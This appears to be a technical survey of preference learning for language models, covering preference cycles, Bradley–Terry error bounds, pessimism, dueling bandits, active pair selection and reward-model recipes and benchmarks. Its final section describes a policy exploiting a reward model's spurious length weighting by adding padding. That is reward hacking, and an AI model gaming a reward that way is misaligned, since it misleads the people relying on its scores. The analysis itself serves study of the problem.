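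GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-random cycles support the reply, as does GPT-4-Turbo's higher rate of cycles when models were close in quality. People are unreliable too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator in two datasets of human preference scores treated similar prompts inconsistently. But noise does not explain the Arena results, because Xing's cyclic component exceeded sampling noise and the lopsided votes between related models appeared in both Arena datasets.

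Another reply is that cycles come from averaging over people. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) accept in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that individuals may have transitive preferences, but argue that populations often don't. Averaging over people can't explain the cycles of a single language-model judge, and averaging over instructions made those cycles disappear. The question is still open for human votes. When Bakshi and colleagues allowed each model's score to vary across 20 topics, the extra lopsidedness remained, but they could not separate the effects of differences between voters from those of similarity between the answers.

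The human data are much stronger evidence that log-odds fail to add up than that preferences form strong cycles. Votes between near-copies are too lopsided for log-odds to add up, and the judgments of legislative districts described earlier violated strong stochastic transitivity without forming any cycles. Bakshi and colleagues also found that models with a vector for each competitor, including the General Preference Model, predicted new Arena votes almost no better than ordinary scores. If strong cycles were common between chatbots, these models should have predicted clearly better. This result is little evidence about cycles between individual responses, which could cancel when votes are pooled over prompts. To detect those cycles in people, the same person would have to judge all three pairs among three responses many times, with enough time between sessions to forget earlier answers.

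## How many comparisons are needed, and which ones

If the model is realizable, with true weights θ*, more comparisons can bring the estimated weights closer to θ*. How quickly this happens depends partly on which pairs people compare.

### The bound for linear scores

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

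Here n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of coordinates in the embedding, δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and C is a fixed constant. Let z_i be the embedding difference in the i-th comparison. Then Σ is the average of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ, and ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv) is the root mean square of the numbers v·z_i. The left side is therefore the root mean square error in the estimated score differences over the pairs that people compared.

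The remaining symbol, γ, is a lower limit on the slope of the sigmoid. It depends on L, the greatest length of any embedding, and B, the greatest length allowed for θ. Zhu and colleagues give γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)). If the comparisons leave some direction of θ undetermined, the bound needs a small correction that adds λI to Σ and λB² under the square root, for some positive λ.

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of coordinates takes about twice as many. With 1,000 coordinates, cutting the risk of failure from 5% to 0.05% takes only about 0.5% more comparisons, because d + log(1/δ) rises from about 1,003 to 1,008. The theorem gives no value for C, so a developer can use it to work out how the required number of comparisons changes with the problem, but not the number itself.

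The proof starts from the loss's matrix of second derivatives, which is the average of σ′(θ·z_i)·z_i z_iᵀ, where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. Because each slope is at least γ, moving from θ* by a vector Δ changes the loss by at least g·Δ + ½γ‖Δ‖²_Σ, where g is the gradient of the loss at θ*. The estimate θ̂ minimizes the loss, so this change can't be positive when Δ = θ̂ − θ*, and therefore ½γ‖Δ‖²_Σ ≤ |g·Δ|.

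The gradient g is an average of the n embedding differences, each multiplied by the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and the true probability of a 1. Under realizability these gaps have mean zero, so they mostly cancel. With probability 1 − δ, the length of g, measured with Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ, is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |g·Δ| is at most that length times ‖Δ‖_Σ. Dividing both sides by ½γ‖Δ‖_Σ gives the bound.

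The argument holds only for a fixed embedding. For nonlinear scores, Zhu and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term that depends on how sharply the score curves as a function of its parameters. That term does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

### The price of large scores

The bound depends on n only through γ²n, so a smaller γ requires a larger n. With the formula above, increasing LB from 1 to 5 reduces γ from 1/5.09 to 1/150 and multiplies the required n by about 875.

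However, the paper's statement has LB where its proof has 2LB. The proof is right if L limits the length of each embedding, because one score can then be as high as LB and another as low as −LB, a difference of 2LB. (The statement would be right if L limited the length of embedding differences.) With 2LB, the same change multiplies the required n by about 5.3 million.

Both figures overstate the number of comparisons needed, because the proof assumes the flattest slope and the largest noise for every pair, and these don't occur together. For a single pair compared n times, the standard error of the estimated score difference t is about 1/√(n·σ′(t)). Reducing it to 0.1 takes 400 comparisons when the true difference is 0, about 950 when it is 2, and 2.2 million when it is 10. From 2 to 10, the number of comparisons rises by a factor of about 2,300, which is the square root of 5.3 million. This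 factor is still enormous because the better response practically always wins, whether the difference is 10 or 11.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify margin and connectivity as the factors that determine how much data preference learning needs. If a pair's margin is how far its preference probability is from 50%, pairs with larger margins need fewer judges to order reliably. When 75% of people prefer A to B, a majority vote among 9 independent judges favours A 95% of the time. When only 55% prefer A, the same reliability takes about 270 judges. A lopsided pair is therefore easy to order, even though the size of its score difference is hard to measure.

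Connectivity is how well the comparisons link the items. With one-hot embeddings, as Zhu and colleagues note, Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix whose eigenvalues describe this connectivity. Suppose ten items are equally good and a developer wants to estimate the score difference between two of them with a standard error of 0.5. If the comparisons form a chain with these two items at its ends, the developer needs about 1,300 comparisons. If people compare each item only with one common opponent, which is neither of the two, the developer needs about 290. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs reduces the number to about 140.

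### Accurate scores and bad choices

The bound applies to the pairs in the data, but a developer wants to use the scores to choose good responses, which may differ from the compared ones in other directions. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses, A, B, C and D, and θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, one is between B and C, and none involve D.

| Response | Embedding | True score | Estimated score if B beats C |
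|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.10 |

The comparisons of A with B determine the second weight very accurately. The first weight depends on a single comparison of B with C, which B wins 27% of the time although C is better. When B wins, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the limit of 2 on the length of θ allows. A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimated score, then chooses A instead of D and loses 1 point.

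Averaged over both outcomes, the loss is about 0.27 when n is large. Zhu and colleagues state that it is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although one step of their proof assumes n above 500. They simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, running the simulation 100 times at each size. The error in the Σ norm shrank as n grew, but the greedy policy did not improve.

This is consistent with the bound, because only one of the n comparisons involves the first weight. With 1,000 comparisons, an error of 2.4 in that weight adds only about 0.07 to ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ, and more data of the same kind would never reveal the error.

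### Pessimism

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest average score that any plausible θ gives it. The plausible vectors are those within a distance f of θ̂, where f is the right side of the bound. If φ̄ is the average embedding of the responses that a policy chooses, its pessimistic value is

θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − f·‖φ̄ − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

The second term penalizes choosing responses in directions that the comparisons covered poorly. The reference vector v changes this penalty but not the estimated differences between policies. If the first coordinate is the same in every embedding, it cancels in all the comparisons, and with v = 0 every response would receive a very large penalty for it. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common embedding in the data.

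In the four-response example, v = 0 works. The distance f shrinks like c/√n for some constant c, while the uncertainty about A and B grows like √n, so their penalty stays near c as n grows. The penalty for D is about c/√n, and C has no penalty. If c is 3, the pessimistic values of A and B are about −1.5 and −1.6. The policy picks C, losing 0.1, until n reaches roughly 900, and usually picks D after that.

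The general guarantee is that the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times f·‖φ̄* − v‖_{Σ⁻¹}, where φ̄* is the average embedding of the best policy's responses. The data therefore have to cover the best responses well, but not the bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. For large enough n, every method loses at least a constant times Λ·√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage factor ‖φ̄*‖_{Σ⁻¹} is at most Λ. No estimator can therefore improve how the guarantee depends on d, n and coverage. If coverage is half as good (Λ doubles), a developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

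This penalty is hard to compute for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy as a practical substitute, because the data generally cover the starting policy's responses.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that explicit pessimism is unnecessary when the objective penalizes divergence from a reference policy. Their objective is the average score minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any candidate reward changes each response's probability under the reference policy by at most a factor of exp(η). Data that cover the reference policy therefore also cover every policy that training could produce.

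Under this objective, the number of comparisons needed for a loss below ε grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². The objective is smooth, so near its optimum the loss is proportional to the squared error in the scores, which shrinks as 1/n with n comparisons. However, the number of comparisons needed also includes a factor of η·exp(2η), which rises about 15,000-fold between η = 1 and η = 5. The loss is relative to the best penalized policy, which may score well below the best response.

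This result is consistent with the four-response example, because the guarantee requires every pair that the reference policy could produce to appear in the data at a reasonable rate, and D never appears. If the reference policy gave all four responses equal probability, a penalty with η = 1 would still leave A and B with about 80% of the probability whenever B won its comparison with C. The penalty helps only when the compared responses come from a distribution close to the reference policy.

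### Rankings of several responses

Annotators can also rank K responses at once. The usual model for this is Plackett–Luce, which applies Luce's choice rule repeatedly. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. For scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the probability of the correct order is 0.57 × 0.82 = 0.47.

A developer can maximize the Plackett–Luce likelihood directly or split each ranking into K(K−1)/2 pairs and use the ordinary loss. OpenAI split the rankings when training InstructGPT, an early language model tuned with human feedback. Zhu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to θ*. Their bound for the full-likelihood estimate is larger by a factor of K², but they attribute this to a loose proof, because that estimate has the smaller variance when there is enough data. In simulations with three-dimensional embeddings and 10 to 500 rankings, the full-likelihood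 estimate was more accurate for K = 4, and its advantage was larger for K = 9.

Splitting loses little when the responses are equally good and each has its own free score. The variance formulas for that case show that splitting requires about 6% more rankings for K = 4 and 14% more for K = 9. Treating the pairs as independent is a bigger problem. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs but carries only about as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs but carries about as much as 12. Standard errors that count all 36 pairs as independent are about half as large as they should be. People also find long rankings hard, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to use no more than seven options.

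### Choosing the next pair

In the four-response example, comparing B with C more often is an easier remedy than pessimism. If people make that comparison 11 times, the chance that B wins a majority falls from 27% to 5%. Zhu and colleagues give a general rule, which is to compare the pair whose embedding difference z has the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, the difference that past comparisons cover worst.

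The rule uses only the embeddings, so it doesn't account for how predictable the answer is. A comparison that one response wins 99% of the time gives about 1/25 as much information about the score difference as an even one. The rule could also use many comparisons to measure exactly how bad some strange responses are.

Research on dueling bandits addresses the second problem by penalizing bad choices. In a bandit problem, a learner has to try options to find out how good they are. In each round of the contextual version, the learner sees a context, picks two of K options and observes which one wins. Its regret measures how much better its choices could have been over all the rounds.

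Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, measure regret against an opponent who knows the true preferences. Let f(a,b) be twice the probability that a beats b, minus 1. If the learner picks a and b, the opponent chooses the option c that maximizes the average of f(c,a) and f(c,b), and that average is the regret for the round. If the learner picks at random, the opponent chooses c knowing the probabilities but not the actual picks. In a cycle of three options where each beats the next two-thirds of the time, always picking the same option has a regret of 1/3 per round, while picking among the three at random with equal probability has none.

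Saha and Krishnamurthy's version of realizability requires only that the class of functions under consideration contains the true preference probabilities, so scores need not exist. With K options and linear functions with d weights, their algorithm's total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times √(KdT). The bound on average regret per round is therefore proportional to √(Kd/T), so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds. The algorithm runs in reasonable time, unlike earlier methods with this rate. But its regret and running time both grow with K, so it is better suited to choosing from a short list than from all the texts a language model could write. Saha and Krishnamurthy also give evidence that existing techniques cannot efficiently achieve the same rate without realizability.

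### Choosing a strong opponent

The dueling-bandit guarantee has no factor like 1/γ because it measures regret in win probabilities instead of scores. The factor reappears when the goal is a high score. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, for all earlier methods that collect comparisons during training, the number of comparisons required by the guarantees grows exponentially with R, the range of the scores.

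Comparisons with a much weaker opponent do little to distinguish two good responses. Suppose two candidate responses have scores of 5 and 6. Against an opponent with a score of 0, they win 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, and it takes about 2,000 comparisons of each to make the gap between their win rates twice its standard error. Against an opponent with a score of 5, they win 50% and 73% of the time, and about 33 comparisons of each are enough. A developer who always compares new responses with those of the original model therefore learns less from each comparison as training improves the new responses.

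Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, trains in stages. Each stage has a fixed policy as the opponent, and the training objective includes a bonus for policies that might have a high win rate against it. The resulting policy becomes the opponent in the next stage. While the opponent is far below the best policy, each stage raises the opponent's score by at least a constant amount, so about R stages are enough. Once no response is more than 1 point ahead of the opponent, the shortfall in score is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability.

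The number of comparisons then grows as d·R⁷/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss in score. Exponential growth in R is therefore avoidable in theory, but R⁷ is also very large. It exceeds exp(R) until R reaches about 21.5, a range at which the worst response would beat the best about once in two billion comparisons. If the older bounds grow as exp(2R), the crossing point is about 6.6. The theorem also assumes that preference probabilities, rather than the scores inside a sigmoid, are linear in some features, although an appendix extends it to other classes.

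Wu and colleagues' greedy method uses the reference policy as the opponent, and its total regret grows only as log T. They avoid the problem that Chen and colleagues describe by assuming scores between 0 and 1, which keeps win rates at or below about 73%, well short of 100%. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six options and five-dimensional embeddings, the greedy method did slightly worse than methods with an exploration bonus, but its regret grew at a similar rate.

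### Experiments with active selection

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule about poorly covered differences to language models. Its method, DEPO, averages a model's internal activations over a response and compresses the result to a 512-dimensional embedding. It adds a bonus proportional to √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where V is λI plus the sum of the matrices z_i z_iᵀ from past comparisons. This is the quantity in Zhu and colleagues' rule, up to scale, but here it influences which responses the policy learns to write.

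The table shows results after three rounds of training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no exploration bonus. XPO adds a bonus for responses that might have high scores, and POPO adds Chen and colleagues' bonus for responses that might have high win rates. The first two columns are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the others are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate on held-out prompts | Easy coding problems solved | Medium | Hard |
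|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1% | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2% | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1% | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6% | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

DEPO did best in every column, but on held-out prompts it led POPO by only 0.9 percentage points, and each figure had a reported uncertainty of about 0.5. The gains on easy and medium coding problems are more convincing. In those tests, the program that passed more test cases won, so the preferences had no noise and no finite score difference could describe them exactly. A reward model made the comparisons for the Llama tests, so none of these results show how the methods work with human annotators. They also don't show how many comparisons a bonus saves, because every method trained for the same number of rounds.

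DEPO's gains are better established than the explanation for them. Zhang and colleagues report that the ten most common directions accounted for 59% of the variation in DEPO's embedding differences, compared with 69% for DPO, which suggests broader coverage. They also report an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, which can't be right. If ten directions account for 59% of the variation, their formula gives an effective dimension below 29 out of a possible 512.

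Their theory doesn't explain the gains either. It bounds the performance lost to exploration by a multiple of d√T in general and of √(dT/g) when the comparisons are diverse, where g is the mean squared component of the embedding differences along the direction in which it is smallest. But they assume that these differences have length at most 1, so g can't exceed 1/d and the second bound is no smaller than the first. Both bounds still grow exponentially with the limit on the length of θ.

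Another test of opponents supports Chen and colleagues' argument. When both responses came from the current policy, the final win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When one response came from the original model and the other from the previous round's policy, the win rate was almost the same, at 91.7%, but the average reward was −2.63. One would expect this if win rates against a weak opponent stop distinguishing good policies from better ones.

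Active selection has a longer history in education, where teachers compare pairs of essays instead of marking them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets which found that about ten comparisons per piece of work are generally enough for a reliable scale. This is far fewer than the bounds suggest, partly because each essay in a fixed set needs only one score, and partly because a reliable ranking doesn't require accurate score differences.

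In simulations with one free score per item, Jayasinghe and colleagues found that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on the noise. At low and moderate noise, choosing the pair with the most uncertain preference recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, it was better to choose the pair whose result was expected to most increase the spread of the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty. At moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses had little effect on the ranking. Coin tosses pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between scores without changing which item is ahead. If one item truly beats another 88% of the time, it would win only 77% of comparisons with the coin tosses included, and its estimated lead in score would fall from 2 to about 1.2.

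Choosing pairs adaptively can also make results look better than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite a warning that it inflates the standard measure of reliability in essay comparisons. They prove that their estimates still converge to the true scores if every pair keeps getting a minimum share of the comparisons. A developer can ensure this by choosing the pair at random in a small fraction of comparisons.

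## Reward models for language models

The theory of linear scores takes the embedding φ(x,y) as given. In a reward model, a language model computes it. The language model splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole text. The developer replaces the layer that predicts the next token with a single linear layer, called the head, and the score is

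r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y) + b,

where φ(x,y) is the last token's hidden state in the final layer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard recipe, which discards the outputs at all the other tokens. The constant b cancels in every comparison.

In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, so θ has 4,096 weights. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that linear scores computed from an earlier layer's hidden state beat those from the last layer's at every model size tested.

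### Training the head or the whole network

If the developer freezes the language model and trains only θ, the embedding stays fixed and the linear theory applies exactly, including its error bounds if the model is realizable. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trains reward models this way on a frozen Gemma 2 model, then uses the scores to pick the best of eight responses.

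However, the frozen embedding may not contain what annotators care about in a form the head can use. *OR Else* (2026) froze a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and trained a small nonlinear head on 8,000 comparisons. Although the head had about a million parameters, it correctly predicted only 60–61% of the comparisons it had trained on. Noisy labels could explain part of this low accuracy.

Most developers train the whole network instead, so each comparison changes φ as well as θ, and the loss is no longer convex. Doubling every embedding and halving θ leaves the scores unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine θ separately from φ. Coverage also changes during training, because two responses whose embeddings were nearly identical at the start may have very different embeddings by the end. A developer can freeze the network after training and treat the head as a linear model again,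 but the error bound holds only if the embedding was chosen without using the comparisons, and this embedding was trained on them.

### The training recipe

OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual approach in 2022. Its annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Lambert explains that the pairs drawn from one prompt's ranking are highly correlated, so shuffling them into the dataset made the reward model overfit. OpenAI instead put all of a prompt's pairs into the same batch and averaged their losses.

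Developers now usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting, but published recipes vary. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models to judge cultural propriety, makes two passes. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) makes one pass, saves the model every 20 steps and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Recipe | Passes through the data | Comparisons per batch | Learning rate |
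|---|---|---|---|
| *CRISP*, whole network, 0.6 billion parameters | 2 | 32 | 2×10⁻⁵ |
| *CRISP*, whole network, 4 billion parameters | 2 | 32 | 1×10⁻⁵ |
| *Base Model Choice*, various models | 1 | 64 | 5×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁶, tuned for each model |
| *OR Else*, head only | 3 | 8 | 2×10⁻⁴ |

Some developers also change the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the winner's lead in score when annotators had a strong preference. For example, if annotators grade the winner 5 and the loser 2, the margin can be 3. A lead of 3 then has a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.05. This pushes the scores further apart, but they no longer give preference probabilities, because the model's probabilities for the two possible winners don't sum to 1. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

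An alternative is to multiply each comparison's loss by the strength of the preference, so that one strong preference counts as much as several weak ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used this scaled loss to train a reward model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, citing earlier evidence that it works better than the plain loss or a loss with a margin.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further changes, including a length penalty, separate heads for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and reward centring, which subtracts a running mean from the scores. Centring keeps the scores in a convenient range for reinforcement learning without changing any predicted preference. Developers can also train an ensemble of several reward models, average their scores, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

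### How fast a network on embeddings learns

A typical preference dataset compares each response only once, whereas each player in a tournament meets many others. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) ask why the Bradley–Terry model should work on such sparse data. They answer that the embedding links the comparisons, and they prove how fast the predictions improve when a multilayer network computes the score from a fixed embedding. The paper is the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

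The true score can be any sufficiently smooth function of the embedding's d coordinates. If training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, the divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities is at most a constant times

L·log²(n)·n^(−s/(s+d)), where s = (1+α)·β.

Here n is the number of comparisons, L is the number of layers, and β measures how smooth the true score is. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when near-certain preferences are rarer in the data. The divergence is a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that caps very large errors.

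This rate is extremely slow when d is large. The experiments used embeddings from Gemma 2B, which have 2,048 coordinates. With β = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −4/2052, or −1/513, so halving the last factor takes 2⁵¹³ times as many comparisons, a number with 155 digits. For a linear score, halving the corresponding error takes about twice as many. The theorem shows that the method is right in the limit, but it can't explain why 40,000 comparisons are enough to train a useful model. Presumably the true score depends on far fewer than 2,048 directions, or is close to linear.

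### Whether only the order matters

Sun, Shen and Ton argue that if a developer uses a reward model's scores only to pick the best response, the scores just have to be in the right order, even if the probabilities they imply are wrong. The paper calls this property order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true scores has it.

One theorem guarantees that a model will usually order responses correctly if it nearly always agrees with the annotators and they are nearly always right. The theorem requires agreement above 85%. On average, no model can agree with annotators more often than the annotators agree with the true scores, so the theorem cannot apply if annotators choose the worse response more than 15% of the time. A simpler argument covers noisier data. If annotators favour the better response more than half the time in every pair, the ordering that agrees with them most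 often is the true one.

If only the order of the responses' scores matters, developers can use an ordinary classifier. Sun, Shen and Ton split each comparison into two examples, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train the classifier to predict each response's label from its embedding. The log-odds of the prediction serve as the score. This allows methods such as decision trees, which don't fit easily into a loss based on score differences.

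The classifier estimates how often a response beats its usual opponents. Suppose half of those opponents have a score of 0 and half have a score of 4. A response with a score of 2 then wins 50% of the time and one with a score of 4 wins 74%, so the classifier puts them 1.05 apart instead of 2. The order is still right because both responses face the same opponents. If a developer pairs good responses with good ones and mediocre responses with terrible ones, the mediocre responses will win more often and the classifier will rank them higher.

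### More than 12,000 experiments

Sun, Shen and Ton compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six base models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from Anthropic's two datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing "golden" reward models labelled the comparisons in place of annotators, and made more mistakes when two responses had similar scores. The runs also varied in the number of comparisons, the error rate, how pairs were chosen and the random seed. To test a reward model, the researchers generated 500 responses to each test prompt, used the model to pick one, and measured how much better that response was according to the golden model.

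The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models. With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry models did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and they fell further behind as the error rate rose towards 38%. With annotator quality fixed, the classifiers did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. One test used the same kind of network for both approaches, so the classifiers' advantage doesn't come only from decision trees.

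Comparing responses to different prompts also helped. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators are likely to make mistakes when comparing them. Mixing prompts increases the differences in quality. In a calculation with normally distributed scores, annotators label 67% of pairs correctly when the scores vary little and 84% when the variance is ten times as large. The benefit was largest when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst.

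The result for mixed prompts may not hold for human comparisons. A golden model can compare an answer about tax with an answer about gardening, but a person may find the comparison meaningless. If the golden model was trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, as is usual, the difference between its scores for those two answers is also partly arbitrary.

### Which uses need more than the order

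Picking the best of 500 responses requires only the order of their scores, so these experiments couldn't show whether a model gets the differences between scores right, even though other uses depend on those differences.

| Use of the scores | What they must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | Order within a prompt |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting policy | Score differences within a prompt |
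| Comparing policies by average score | Score differences, in the same unit for every prompt |
| Rejecting responses below a threshold | Score differences and a zero point shared by all prompts |

Suppose three responses have scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, and the starting policy makes them equally likely. With a penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to the exponential of its score, which is 57%, 35% and 8%. Cubing the scores keeps their order but changes the probabilities to 99%, 1% and almost zero. Cubing can also reverse a comparison between policies. A policy that always scores 1.5 has a higher average than one that scores 2 or 0 with equal probability, but after cubing, the second policy has the higher average, 4 compared with 3.4.

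Order consistency is therefore enough for picking the best response, and a classifier is reasonable there, especially with noisy labels. For reinforcement learning, the Bradley–Terry loss is better justified because it is used to estimate score differences, although the estimates are accurate only if the model is close to realizable.

Neither approach provides a threshold for acceptable quality. To address this, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* has the language model give each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one response beats another is then the probability that its rating is higher. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" on some responses tie the scale to absolute quality.

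### Frozen embeddings in practice

Reward models on frozen embeddings take very little compute. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, trained and tested several kinds on 14,000 examples in total. Decision trees took 8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a small network with under 0.6 million parameters took 28 seconds. Partly retraining Gemma 2B took 79 minutes on a graphics processor. The first two times exclude computing the embeddings, but a developer has to do that only once. The language model also produces them anyway while writing its responses.

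The models trained on frozen embeddings matched the retrained Gemma on harmlessness but did worse on helpfulness, where Gemma benefited more from additional and cleaner labels. With few or very noisy labels, the frozen-embedding models did as well as Gemma or better. One would expect this if the frozen embedding already captures most of what makes a response harmful, while helpfulness depends on details that the network must be retrained to represent.

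A later experiment suggests that the source of the labels can matter more than whether training changes the embedding. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) first adapted a language model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 95,017 comparisons, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. They then froze the model. Two stronger language models graded 18,800 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, and the researchers trained five linear probes, one for each quality, to predict these grades from the frozen hidden states. A sigmoid keeps each probe's output between 1 and 5, and the reward is the average of the five outputs.

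| Training | Average accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Average accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| Grades only, original network | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| Comparisons, then one probe for the average grade | 65.9% | 67.0% |
| Comparisons, then five probes | 66.0% | 68.1% |

Adapting the network added only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Training on grades for 18,800 responses, with a network that had never trained on these comparisons, worked better than training on five times as many comparisons. The graders were language models, so this result doesn't conflict with the evidence that people compare better than they grade. They were also much stronger than the model being trained, so the experiment doesn't show that grades are better in general.

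### What benchmark accuracy predicts

Reward-model benchmarks measure how often the better response gets the higher score. In most RewardBench 2 categories, a correct response must score above three incorrect ones, so guessing scores about 25%. JudgeBench uses pairs of correct and incorrect answers to hard problems. RM-Bench varies length and formatting to test whether they affect which response scores higher. Wang and colleagues added 1,000 pairs of responses from educational software, in which professional teachers had chosen the better one. Guessing scores 50% on the pairs in these last three datasets.

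| Model | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B v0.2, Bradley–Terry | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% |
| ArmoRM 8B, several qualities combined | 65.4% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| GLM5.3-flash, a general model acting as judge | 68.8% | 61.6% | 79.9% | 60.1% |
| ProbeRM 8B | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% |

The best model on RewardBench 2 predicts the teachers' choices only slightly better than guessing, about 8 points behind ProbeRM. A high score on public benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will predict the choices of a new group of annotators. The table also shows that a prompted language model can now compete with small trained reward models, although Lambert describes the trained models as generally ahead on such tests.

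*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark is a good guide to how well it picks the best of several responses. For reinforcement learning, the paper calls accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to copy a top model's recipe instead of using the model itself. This makes sense because the benchmark checks how a reward model orders responses that other models wrote, while reinforcement learning depends on score differences among responses that the new policy writes. Reward models can also rank differently on picking the best response than on judging pairs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, the head that did best at picking the best response was the worst on recent judging benchmarks.

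### Features that nobody asked for

A reward model gives weight to anything that helps predict the winner, including features that annotators don't care about. Suppose they care only about completeness, and the more complete of two responses wins 88% of the time. The responses always differ in length by 100 words, and the more complete one is longer in 80% of pairs. If the embedding records length but not completeness, the longer response wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 73% of comparisons, and maximum likelihood gives each extra 100 words a weight of about 1. A policy can gain 3 points by adding 300 words of padding. The reward model predicts that the padded response will beat the unpadded one 95% of the time, but these annotators would choose it half the time.

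How a developer collects pairs can cause the same problem. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a head trained on pairs of one human-written and one model-written response. The head learned to recognize human authorship. On a benchmark where models had written both responses, its preferences were the opposite of the correct ones.

Features other than length can also mislead reward models. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a flawed one of similar length and style. The flaws include false authority, missing steps in an argument and the removal of appropriate caveats. Eight reward models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of test pairs, and larger models weren't consistently better. For some flaws, particular models scored the flawed response higher in most pairs. When the flawed response left out caveats,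 one 3-billion-parameter model scored the good response higher in only 21% of pairs.

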